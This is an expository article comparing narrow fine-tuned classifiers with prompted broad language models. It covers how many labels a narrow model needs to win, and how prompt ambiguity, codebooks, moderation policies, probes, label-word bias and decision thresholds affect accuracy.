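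In *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, gives more general advice, which he dates to 1995: when solving a problem, "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Ng and Jordan cite this advice as a common reason to prefer discriminative methods. It implies that someone who needs a classifier should not first model the whole distribution of inputs, and that someone who needs answers for a few particular inputs should not learn a rule for all inputs. Vapnik illustrates the second point with a contest to predict which molecules bind to a target, with 1,909 training examples. A method that learned a general rule scored 74.5%, and one that also used the unlabelled test molecules scored 82.3%. The second method had more information, though, so the narrower question may not explain all of the improvement.

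Vapnik's advice applies when data are limited, because a general model is more complex and therefore more likely to learn chance patterns. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) states this condition explicitly. Because of it, the advice does not predict the generalisation paradox. An LLM seems to violate the advice, since its developers train it to predict text of every kind, but pretraining draws on plentiful unlabelled text and uses up none of the scarce labelled examples.

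Most of the narrow models that beat LLMs also go against Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem as a step towards a specific one. BERT learned to fill in missing words before it was fine-tuned to classify, and this general training reduces the number of labels needed. In Baral and colleagues' Nepali test, a pretrained encoder fine-tuned on a tenth of the labels beat a word-count classifier trained on all of them. Vapnik's advice is still a reasonable guide to the last stage of training, where labels are scarce, but it does not show that a model should be narrow from the start.

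### Break-even points on eight datasets

Pecher and colleagues measured break-even points on eight English datasets with eight models. They fine-tuned two small encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled sets that grew from one example per category to the full training set. The other six were general models, from the small Flan-T5 to LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, which they used with and without labelled examples in the prompt. They ran each fine-tuning experiment 100 times, each time with a new random data split, choice of labels and starting weights. They ran the general models 20 times each, or 10 for GPT-4o-mini because of its cost.

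The first break-even point is where the encoder's average macro-F1 overtakes the general model's. The second, which allows for chance variation, is where the encoder's average minus one standard deviation exceeds the general model's average plus one standard deviation. The table gives both points for the best model of each kind.

| Dataset and task | Against prompting: average | Allowing for variance | Against examples in the prompt: average | Allowing for variance |
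|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative phrase) | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 350 | 700 | 500 | never |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no question about a passage) | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | never |
| AG News (4 news topics) | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| TREC (6 types of question) | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
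| SNIPS (7 kinds of request to an assistant) | 30 | 40 | 50 | never |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

The headline average of about 100 labels is a poor guide to any one of these tasks. It seems to come from performance averaged over the datasets. The eight break-even points against prompting have a mean of 680 and a median of 195, and each is either at most 40 or at least 350. Someone planning to collect labels would do better to ask whether their task resembles those in the low group or the high group.

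Pecher and colleagues report that allowing for variance in results raises the number of labels a narrow model needs by 100% to 200% on average. When the comparison is with a model prompted without examples, the increases in their table are smaller, averaging about 60%, because that model gives nearly the same results on every run. When the prompt includes examples, results depend heavily on which ones the developer chooses. On SNIPS, the encoder was ahead on average after 50 labels, but its lead never exceeded the combined variation in the two models' results, even with all 15,000 labels.

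The four binary tasks needed many more labels than the others, and the number of categories is probably only part of the reason. A label that picks one of 14 categories carries more information than a yes or no, but the multi-class tasks are also about topics and requests, where single words often reveal the category. A request to play a song and a request to book a restaurant share little vocabulary, so an encoder's error falls quickly as labels are added. In BoolQ, no word signals "yes" because the answer depends on how the question relates to the passage. BERT, the smaller encoder, failed to beat most of the other approaches on BoolQ even with the full training set.

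SST-2 is an easier task for an encoder, but it is probably also easy for a prompted model, because "positive" and "negative" need little explanation. The prompted model's error rate is therefore low, and the encoder needs more labelled examples to match it.

The prompts also affected the numbers. Pecher and colleagues developed one prompt format on Mistral-7B and used it for every model, giving category names without definitions. In TREC, the name for questions about abbreviations was "Expression", which few readers would guess. Definitions might have raised the break-even point of 30 considerably. For BoolQ, the researchers asked the models whether the passage contains the answer, although the task is to answer the question, so even 4,250 may be too low.

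Larger general models were not consistently harder to beat. In Edwards and Camacho-Collados's tests on AG News, RoBERTa needed 300 labels to overtake Flan-T5 with examples in the prompt, but only 50 to overtake the best of the largest models. Flan-T5 had already been trained on AG News. Prior training on a task can therefore increase the number of labels a narrow model needs to overtake a broad one by more than extra size does.

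### Stronger broad models

All the general models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. The closest thing to a replication with a newer model is *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026). Its broad model was Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. Jev returns a probability for each option the user supplies, rather than writing text, and it can do this on any subject without labelled examples.

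Iqbal and colleagues compared Jev with DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder. They fine-tuned the encoder on 100, 250, 500 and more labels, up to the full training set, and counted it as ahead only when the 95% interval for its lead in macro-F1 was entirely above zero. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small LLM, with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on top of a compressed copy of the model.

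| Dataset | Categories | Jev's macro-F1 | DeBERTa's lead with all labels | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels Qwen needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) | 3 | 0.514 | 0.189 | 100–250 | at most 100 |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 0.752 | 0.118 | 250–500 | at most 100 |
| TREC-6 (types of question) | 6 | 0.922 | 0.049 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (requests to an assistant) | 64 | 0.908 | 0.031 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
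| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 0.978 | 0.002 | never clearly ahead | 500–2,500 |

TREC appears in both studies. RoBERTa or BERT needed 30 labels to overtake the best prompted model of 2024, while DeBERTa needed about 765 for its average score to overtake Jev's, which is the comparable measure. Part of this 25-fold difference comes from the instructions, because Jev received a one-sentence description of each category. The rest is probably because Jev is a better model. The learning-curve account predicts that a narrow model needs more labels to overtake a better prompted model.

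In these results, tasks with more categories needed more labels, the opposite of what Pecher and colleagues found. The gap between the broad model's performance and the best the narrow model can reach can explain both patterns. In the table, the break-even point is higher where DeBERTa's final lead is smaller. Jev was poor at recognising hate speech, so DeBERTa needed only a few hundred labels to beat it. On CLINC150, Jev made so few mistakes that even 14,939 labels gave DeBERTa no clear lead. Iqbal and colleagues point to the number of labels per category as a second factor, which they can't separate from the first. A budget of 2,500 labels provides 833 per category on a three-way task but only 17 on CLINC150.

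Results on the two assistant datasets probably overstate how well Jev performs. Every model chose from only 18 to 22 options, always including the correct one, instead of all 64 or 150. With the full list, a model without training on the task would find it harder, and a narrow model might need fewer labelled examples to match it.

The label counts also exclude the separate development set of 498 to 2,994 labelled examples that Iqbal and colleagues used at every budget to choose the training settings and the best version of DeBERTa. A developer with only 100 labels has no such set. When the team reran the experiment with a fifth of each budget set aside for these choices, DeBERTa's macro-F1 on financial sentiment with 100 labels fell from 0.643 to 0.510. Its break-even ranges did not change, so the extra labels mattered mainly for very small budgets.

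The fine-tuned Qwen model's results show that the number of labels needed depends on what a model can do before fine-tuning. With 100 labels, a third of the categories in CLINC150 had no examples, and DeBERTa's macro-F1 was 0.763 below Jev's. Qwen, which could already use the names and descriptions of the options, was only 0.026 below. It needed labels to refine distinctions it could already roughly make, whereas DeBERTa had to learn every category from its examples. But Qwen's lead on CLINC150 at 2,500 labels was tiny and vanished in the rerun.

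Iqbal and colleagues did not test the leading commercial LLMs, so these figures don't show how many labels a narrow model would need to beat the best broad models of late 2026. It should need more on tasks that those models handle better than Jev.

### When the curve is not smooth

The smooth curve in the worked example is an average over many tasks or runs. *Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) shows what a single user might see instead. Lucca used 722 emails from one inbox and set aside 135 for testing. Lucca recorded the hypotheses in a private repository before the study's fine-tuning runs, so the results could not influence them, and published them later.

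A word-count classifier identified the type of email correctly in 68% of cases after 50 labels and 73% after 587. Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B, two small open models of the same kind as Jev, scored 53% without training, so the classifier needed fewer than 50 labels to match them. These two models are weak comparisons, because always guessing the most common type would have scored 58.5%. In Lucca's earlier work on the same inbox, a classifier trained on about 200 labels did not significantly outperform the best commercial model.

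Tev1-0.8B, fine-tuned on the same labels, had an accuracy of 49% with 50 labels, 78% with 300, 79% with 400 and 74% with all 587. The final drop may be chance, because it amounts to six emails and the 95% interval around each score is about 15 percentage points wide. Of the two narrow models, the word-count classifier was more accurate at first and the fine-tuned model was more accurate from 300 labels, but this change in order is uncertain for the same reason.

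A training set can also have enough examples in total but too few in some categories. The 587 training emails included only seven offers and eight pieces of spam, and the word-count classifier never predicted either category, even though it gave rare categories extra weight in training. The fine-tuned models sometimes found spam. Lucca suggests having at least 15 examples of every category before fine-tuning again. For rare categories, that may mean labelling many more emails than the average number of examples per category would imply.

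### Labels from the broad model

A developer with too few labels can use the broad model to generate more. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) tests this on medical images, using BiomedCLIP, a broad model for biomedical images and text. On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images, BiomedCLIP had an AUROC of about 0.84 without training, while a network trained on 100 correct labels reached 0.868. With 50 correct labels or fewer, adding thousands of BiomedCLIP's labels raised the network's AUROC by up to 0.267. With 100 or more, adding BiomedCLIP's labels lowered the AUROC. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, the switch from helping to hurting happened between 250 and 500 correct labels. In these tests, the switch happened at the break-even point, after which the errors in the broad model's labels outweighed their benefit.

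A narrow model can score higher than the broad model that labelled its training data. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) used an LLM to label tweets for hate speech, then fine-tuned BERT on only the LLM's high-confidence labels. On one dataset, the LLM had an AUROC of 0.945, while BERT reached 0.967 without any human labels from that dataset. Leaving out the doubtful cases may have kept many of the LLM's mistakes out of the training data. For a developer deciding whether to pay for human labels, the baseline to beat on that dataset is therefore BERT's 0.967.

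## What a written instruction leaves out

A prompt describes the boundary between categories, but a label shows which side a particular example falls on. Suppose the company with the chatbot asks an LLM to flag "requests for help with a crime". It's unclear from that phrase whether a question about how burglars pick locks counts. If the company's labelled messages include a few such questions, a narrow model can learn the answer from them. Part of the narrow model's advantage may come from this better information about the task.

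### The cost of an ambiguous prompt

McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, turn this idea into a formula. They study broad models that take an input and a task and return a prediction without further training. Such a model usually has no direct access to the task, *t*. It gets a representation of the task, *r*, which for an LLM is the prompt. If the same prompt could stand for several tasks, some loss is unavoidable:

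Δ = h(y|x, r) − h(y|x, t)

Here *x* is the input, such as a patient's record, and *y* is the correct label. The function *h* measures an ideal predictor's average remaining uncertainty about the label. h(y|x, r) is that uncertainty when the predictor is given the input and the prompt, and h(y|x, t) is the uncertainty when it is given the input and the exact task. Δ is never negative, because the prompt adds no information once the exact task is given. It is zero if the prompt identifies the task completely. A model's total error is Δ plus the loss from making poor use of the input and the prompt, and better training can reduce only that loss.

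McDermott and colleagues give the example of a model that must "predict readmission", which could mean that a patient returns to hospital within 7 days or within 30. Suppose that the two meanings are equally likely and that 12% of patients return between days 8 and 30 (the numbers are invented). Even a model that perfectly predicts the day each patient will return can be sure of the right label only for patients who return within 7 days or do not return within 30, because both meanings give them the same label. For the remaining 12%, the label is "yes" under one meaning and "no" under the other, so the model will be wrong about half of them on average, or 6% of all patients. If *h* is measured in bits, the label for each of these patients has one bit of uncertainty, and Δ is 0.12 bits per patient.

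The 6% is an average over hospitals. A model that always uses 30 days makes no errors at a hospital that means 30 days and errs on 12% of patients at one that means 7. If nine hospitals in ten mean 30 days, the average error falls to 1.2%, but the error at the tenth hospital is still 12%. Broad training probably teaches an LLM what people usually mean by a phrase, which is little help to a user who means something else.

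A few labelled examples can show which task the hospital has in mind. A single patient who returned on day 20 and is labelled "no" rules out the 30-day meaning. Among 20 randomly chosen patients, the chance that none returned between days 8 and 30 is 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, so 20 labels cut the expected error from 6% to about 0.5%. Adding "within 7 days" to the prompt would do even better and require no labels. Labels are more useful when the boundary is hard to put into words, or when nobody has noticed that the wording is ambiguous. A developer can put them in a broad model's prompt instead of training a narrow model on them, because in this theory labelled examples are one more way to represent a task.

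### The best possible broad model

McDermott and colleagues also show that, on any single task, the best possible broad model cannot beat the best possible model for that task alone. Without limits on either model, they tie, because both return the true probability of each label. With limits, such as a maximum size, the broad model must meet them and also do well on other tasks. The candidates for the single task then include every acceptable broad model as well as models that can do only that task, so the best of them is at least as good as the best broad model.

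The paper calls this result obvious, but it rules out breadth itself as the reason a broad model wins, because breadth does not raise the highest achievable score on a task. A broad model that beats every narrow one must owe its lead to something else, such as its size or what it learned from more data.

The result compares the best scores the models could reach. A model trained on finite data may fall far short of its best, so a narrow model trained on 500 labels won't necessarily win. The limits are also rarely equal in practice, since an LLM can be hundreds of times as large as an encoder. The result is therefore consistent with DeBERTa not clearly outperforming Jev on CLINC150. It also allows ties, so it can't by itself explain why a narrow model would be better. An ambiguous prompt can explain this, because it lowers the best score the broad model could reach.

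### Categories that differ from their names

Political scientists who sort texts usually define their categories in a codebook, with exceptions and examples. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) points out that the same word can mean different things in different codebooks. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. An LLM given only the word "protest" can't follow both definitions. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, a mob that beats police officers is a "violent political demonstration" and not a riot, because a riot can't involve a state force.

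Halterman and Keith gave the full codebooks to LLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that the models had trouble following them. Fine-tuning on texts coded by people improved performance by up to 55%.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written rules help. Models read a news report and chose which of 15 actions one political actor had directed at another. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging it counts as protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged a macro-F1 of 0.457 with only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with a fuller codebook that included worked examples and rules for confusing cases. On the simpler question of whether an action was cooperation or conflict, the fuller codebook added only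 0.02 to a score of 0.893. Written rules seem to matter most where the categories depart from everyday language.

The rules still contained more information than the models used. An older specialised system scored 0.824 on the same 15 categories without training on labelled examples of the task. Its designers rewrote the coding rules as statements for a language model to check against the text, then combined the results with a hand-built decision tree. They also introduced the benchmark, so they may have fitted the tree to it. Even so, the difference suggests that much of the LLMs' error came from poor use of the instructions, which is separate from Δ. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in a codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed, although the order carries no information about the categories.

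Often there is no codebook to put in the prompt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicates published political-science studies with LLMs. Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so the researchers reconstructed the rules from the articles, using GPT-5.5 to help draft them. When the codebook is unpublished, the labelled texts may be the most complete record left of what the annotators did.

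### When the rules change

A model that applies written rules should change its answers when the rules change. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,000 texts and four sets of content rules, for comments on a news livestream, live chat at esports events, shopping reviews and discussions on a coding platform. The shopping rules forbid all insults, while the esports rules forbid only insults about gender and a few kinds of hate and discrimination. An ordinary insult therefore breaks the rules in a shopping review but not in esports chat.

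GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules, where about half of the chat messages it flagged were allowed. Dong and colleagues conclude that models react more to offensive words than to the rules in the prompt.

The drop in precision is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Insults are by far the most common violation, so many more texts probably break the shopping rules than the esports rules. That difference alone could lower precision this much. For example, a model that caught 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 20% of allowed texts under both sets of rules would have a precision of 0.77 if 45% of the texts were violations, but 0.50 if 20% were. It would be better to measure how often a model changes its answer on texts that one set of rules allows and another forbids.

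The labels are also not fully independent of the models tested. Three LLMs produced them, including DeepSeek-v3.1, which was itself one of the more than 20 models in the test. People decided only the cases in which all three disagreed. If LLMs share a tendency to react to offensive words, some of the labels contain the same mistake, and the benchmark understates the problem. Reasoning in writing before answering raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 over the four sets of rules from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. The models named in the results date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may follow such rules better.

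Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a more direct test on the three political datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared. They kept each codebook's definitions but attached each one to a different category's name, so a model that applied the definitions would give every text a new label. Mistral-7B did so for only 11% of the reports on US protests, 13% of the reports on violence in Pakistan and 3% of the sentences from party manifestos. It gave the original label for 56%, 21% and 30%. Llama-3.3-70B, about ten times as large, gave the new label for about 25%, 25% and 0% of a smaller sample.

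This is a harsh test, because even a person who found the definition of a riot under the heading "assassination" might well suspect a misprint and ignore it. The result shows that familiar names can outweigh definitions in these models, but a more realistic change to a definition, such as dropping one exception, might cause fewer errors.

### Models trained to read a policy

Developers can also train a model specifically to apply whatever policy it receives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one such model. Another is CoPE, which Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) made by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. CoPE takes a written policy and a text and returns 1 or 0. It is narrow in that it does only one kind of job, although the policy can vary.

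Its training data pair the same texts with contradictory policies. A post that belittles an ethnic group might break a strict hate-speech policy but be acceptable under one that forbids only threats of violence. A model that ignores the policy can't get both cases right. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they then made three to five small variants of each version, for instance by removing one group from the list of protected groups.

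They also tried to make the policies unambiguous. They had Claude 3 Opus reword each policy without changing its meaning, and labelled the same texts under both wordings with SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4. They reviewed the texts whose labels differed, clarified the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9. In McDermott and colleagues' terms, they were reducing Δ before training the model.

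| Test set | CoPE (F1, %) | GPT-4o (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (own data) | 91 | 87 |
| Toxic speech (own data) | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content (own data) | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm (own data) | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment (own data) | 73 | 30 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS, a public dataset) | 84 | 84 |

CoPE beat GPT-4o only on data labelled by CoPE's own developers, and tied on the public dataset. The test used policies and texts that CoPE had not seen in training, but the policies were variants of familiar ones, and the labels came from the same process as the training labels. On harassment, GPT-4o flagged only 17% of the violations and had no false positives, so it may have applied the policy more narrowly than the people who wrote it. The results suggest that a 9-billion-parameter model can learn to apply clear written rules about as well as GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. They reveal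 little about vague rules, because the developers required every policy to be clear.

Roblox Guard 1.0 is a guard model from the gaming platform Roblox, whose rules cover unusual matters such as asking for donations and directing users to other platforms. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 384,000 examples with several sets of categories. About 174,000 were synthetic. For these, an LLM used Roblox's policy to write prompts designed to get a chatbot to break it, three other models answered the prompts, and further LLMs judged the answers.

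On 2,872 exchanges labelled by Roblox's policy experts, Roblox Guard had an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. When Nandwana and colleagues trained the same model without synthetic examples derived from Roblox's rules, its F1 was only 20.3%. Its performance on those rules therefore depended heavily on the examples, although they present it as a model that adapts to new sets of rules. On some public datasets it did worse than other guard models. For example, its F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset was 70.3%, compared with 82.1% for Google's ShieldGemma.

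The synthetic examples were generated from the policy document, not from human decisions, so the document evidently contained much of what the model needed. Turning the text into examples made that information usable. A better prompt might have had some of the same effect on GPT-4o. When Nandwana and colleagues checked GPT-4o as a judge on a different set labelled by experts, its F1 was 85.6%, though that set may have been easier.

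### Longer prompts and more examples

McDermott and colleagues show that, for an ideal predictor, adding another representation of the task, such as labelled examples alongside a definition, lowers Δ or leaves it unchanged. Real models can get worse when the prompt gets longer, so adding more examples may not make up for the missing information.

Mishra and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. The first had only the category names, and the second had the codebook. The third had no definitions but included the 8 to 20 labelled texts most similar to the text the model had to classify. The table gives the weighted F1 of each.

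| Dataset | Model | Names only | Codebook | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party manifestos (49 categories) | Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.555 |
| Party manifestos (49 categories) | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.443 | 0.485 | 0.610 |
| US protests | Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.710 |
| US protests | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.685 |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 categories) | Mistral-7B | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.778 |
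| Violence in Pakistan (12 categories) | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.591 | 0.704 | 0.805 |

The codebook added about 0.1 on violence in Pakistan but little or nothing on the other two datasets. Similar examples beat the codebook in every row. Giving Llama both the examples and the codebook lowered its score on the manifestos from 0.610 to 0.570, although an ideal predictor would ignore information it didn't need.

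The choice of examples mattered. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons that Mishra and colleagues made. In the GMP benchmark, adding two examples to the prompt raised the average F1 by only 0.03.

So the objection is partly right, because examples in the prompt can make up for much of what the instructions lack. But Mishra and colleagues needed a pool of about 4,700 to 21,000 labelled texts to find similar examples for every new text, which is more than enough to fine-tune an encoder. They also tried giving each text the most common label among its retrieved neighbours, without using an LLM. On the manifestos and the violence data, this vote achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's improvement over the codebook prompt. The LLM added most when the neighbours' labels were evenly split. A broad model with this kind of prompt gets much of its accuracy from thousands of labels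 for the task, as a narrow classifier does.

### Labels can teach the wrong rule

Labels record what annotators did, which may differ from what the codebook required. McDermott and colleagues define a task by the probability of each label for each input, so in their theory the annotators' habits are part of the task. Suppose a hospital wants to predict unplanned readmissions, but its staff also label planned returns as readmissions. A narrow model can learn this mistake and score higher on test data that contains it, as with the annotators' habits in the Nepali test. A broad model that follows the written definition will be marked wrong on the planned returns.

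Mishra and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets. Fine-tuning improved F1 in all six cases. But when the researchers repeated the test with swapped definitions, the models gave the original label more often than before fine-tuning in every case, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The rate at which they followed the new definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points. Training had made the models better at reproducing the annotators' labels without making them rely more on the codebook. The protest data also included 40 cases of identical training texts with conflicting labels.

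When annotators may have strayed from the written rule, a narrow model can score higher either because it applies the rule better or because it copies the annotators' mistakes. Experts can check this by applying the rule to the texts on which the two models disagree, without seeing the original labels. If they mostly agree with the broad model, the narrow model's lead came from copying mistakes.

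The same problem arises when an organisation revises its rules, because existing labels still reflect the old rules. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions but left the old labels on the examples in the prompt, Mistral's F1 under the new rules was about 0.02. Once they changed the labels to match, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset.

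## From what a model represents to the answer it gives

A broad model can answer badly even when the prompt is clear and the model has already computed the information it needs. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found a large gap between the information represented in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and the answers it gives. In this model, an image encoder called CLIP turns the image into vectors, and a small network passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers tested it on ImageNet, a dataset of photos sorted into 1,000 categories of objects and animals.

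| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| LLaVA names the object in its own words | 22.8% |
| Take whichever of the 1,000 names LLaVA finds most probable | 35.3% |
| The same, after discounting names that are probable without the image | 47.6% |
| Linear probe on LLaVA's last layer | 77.1% |
| LLaVA with its connecting network fine-tuned | 85.7% |
| CLIP alone, with a linear layer trained on top | 85.2% |

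The first four rows use the same LLaVA weights and differ only in how the researchers got a category from the model. The probe and the two fine-tuned models learned from ImageNet's labelled training images.

### The last steps of a prompted answer

Suppose the company with the chatbot asks an LLM to answer 1 if a message requests help with a crime and 0 if it doesn't. The last layer's activations at the final token form a vector *h*, from which the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, most LLMs store a list of weights for each token in their vocabulary. If the lists for "1" and "0" are *u₁* and *u₀*, the probabilities of the two answers are proportional to exp(*u₁·h*) and exp(*u₀·h*). The score is the share that goes to "1":

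p₁ / (p₁ + p₀) = σ((u₁ − u₀)·h)

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A probe on the same vector would have the score σ(*w·h + b*), so the prompted answer is also a linear classifier, with *w* = *u₁* − *u₀* and *b* = 0. The model learned these weights by predicting "1" and "0" in text of every kind, not from labelled examples of the task. The earlier layers can make up for this, because the instruction affects *h*, and a capable model computes an *h* for which the fixed weights give the right answer.

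The formula separates three kinds of error. If the weights point in the wrong direction, criminal requests won't reliably score higher than innocent ones, and no threshold can fix that. If the order is right but all the scores are too high, changing the offset or threshold fixes it. If the scores are too close to 0 or 1, they are misleading as probabilities, but the order is unaffected.

### How much the answer loses

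Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, compared a prompted answer with a probe on the same model's last layer. They gave Qwen3-8B the hospital discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. The prompted answer had an average AUROC of 0.858 over 11 types of cancer, and the probe, trained on 8,126 labelled records, had 0.868. The fixed weights that produce the prompted answer were therefore nearly as good as the probe's fitted weights. Rewording the question made a larger difference than fitting the probe, as the prompt with the original wording had an AUROC of only 0.828.

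*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a much bigger loss when Llama 3.1 8B labels queries by the capabilities they require, with three labels per query. In 29.6% of queries, the probes got all three labels right and the model's written answer didn't. The reverse happened in 3.6%. But the probes had been trained on labelled queries, while the prompt contained four examples, so the probes also had better information about the boundaries between categories. Whether a patient died is already clearly defined, which may be why the probe added so little in the cancer study.

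A probe's success also reveals little about how the model works. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that probing measures whether information is available in the activations, and that the model may never use it.

LLaVA had the information available but had rarely seen it paired with the right word. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet category appeared in LLaVA's training data. Accuracy was 82.7% for categories with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% for those with fewer than 10. CLIP's accuracy was unrelated to these counts, so the image encoder could recognise the rare objects, but the language model had not learned to connect CLIP's vectors for them with their names. Fine-tuning fixed this and didn't require classification examples. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 97.6% after training on plain questions and answers,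 and to 92.0% after training on captions that named the flower.

Some of the gap came from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact category name. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gave models the full list of names and matched any answer outside the list to the name closest in meaning. This raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, a later model, from 43.4% to 52.7%, but GPT-4o's only from 75.4% to 76.4%.

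They also had annotators relabel the images in 625 of the 1,000 categories. The categories left out were mostly animals that only experts can tell apart. With the new labels, GPT-4o scored 82.4% and EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at 90%, so EVA-02's lead fell from 14 points to 8. On images whose single correct label differed from the original, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the original annotators' mistakes, as narrow models did in the text comparisons.

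### Label words

A model may prefer one label word to another whatever the input is. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) documented this in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Given one negative and one positive film review as examples and then the input "N/A", which has no sentiment, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a score of 61.8%. On DBPedia, which has equal numbers of texts in each category, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it tended to favour names that are common on the web. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples followed by one negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. For one set of four examples, changing their order moved accuracy from 54% to 93%.

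Their remedy, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability the same label gets for an empty input. In the film example, a review then counts as positive if p/0.618 is greater than (1 − p)/0.382, that is, if *p* is above 0.618. With two labels, the method just moves the threshold. It needs no labelled examples beyond those in the prompt. On AG News, with no examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. The discount for common names in the LLaVA table has a similar purpose.

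More recent models can still be sensitive to the label itself. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu asked LLMs to choose between (A), flag a text as unsafe, and (B), leave it alone, then swapped the letters for four models on three datasets. In 4 of the 12 cases, the swap changed whether the model mostly missed unsafe texts or mostly flagged safe ones. All four involved Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B, fairly small models from 2024, so the best current models may not be this sensitive.

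Synonyms can also split the probability of the correct answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". If only one of them is on the list of permitted answers, the probability of the other is not counted. Suppose an LLM checking a message gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3, "harmful" 0.2, "dangerous" 0.1 and "safe" 0.4. A program that compares only "safe" with "unsafe" will let the message through, although the model gave a total of 0.6 to words that mean unsafe.

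*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that synonyms can change the answer only if the probability outside the list is at least as large as the leading answer's margin over the runner-up. In the invented case, 0.3 is outside the list and the margin is 0.1, so they can. If the permitted answers had 0.55 and 0.35, they couldn't, because only 0.1 would be outside the list and the margin would be 0.2. When the researchers listed the permitted answers in the prompt and added two examples, synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. The problem is therefore easy to avoid, and probably explains little of the gap in recent comparisons that list the categories.

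### A threshold nobody tuned

A developer who prompts an LLM usually takes the more probable answer, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The cancer study, in which about 16% of the patients died, shows how much this threshold can hurt performance.

| Prompt for Qwen3-8B | AUROC | Accuracy | Patients predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 69% |
| Better wording | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
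| Better wording and five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| Better wording and five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |
| Better wording and a fitted threshold | 0.858 | 86.5% | 9% |

Adding labelled patients to the prompt made the model worse at ranking patients by risk but raised its accuracy by almost eight points. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gain to the model predicting fewer deaths. It had predicted far too many before, and most of the patients in the examples had survived. Choosing similar patients instead of random ones made no difference to accuracy. Fitting one threshold per cancer type on a separate set of labelled patients did better than adding either kind of example.

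The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because predicting survival for everyone would be right 83.6% of the time. To warn most of the patients at risk, a hospital would need to lower the threshold and accept lower accuracy.

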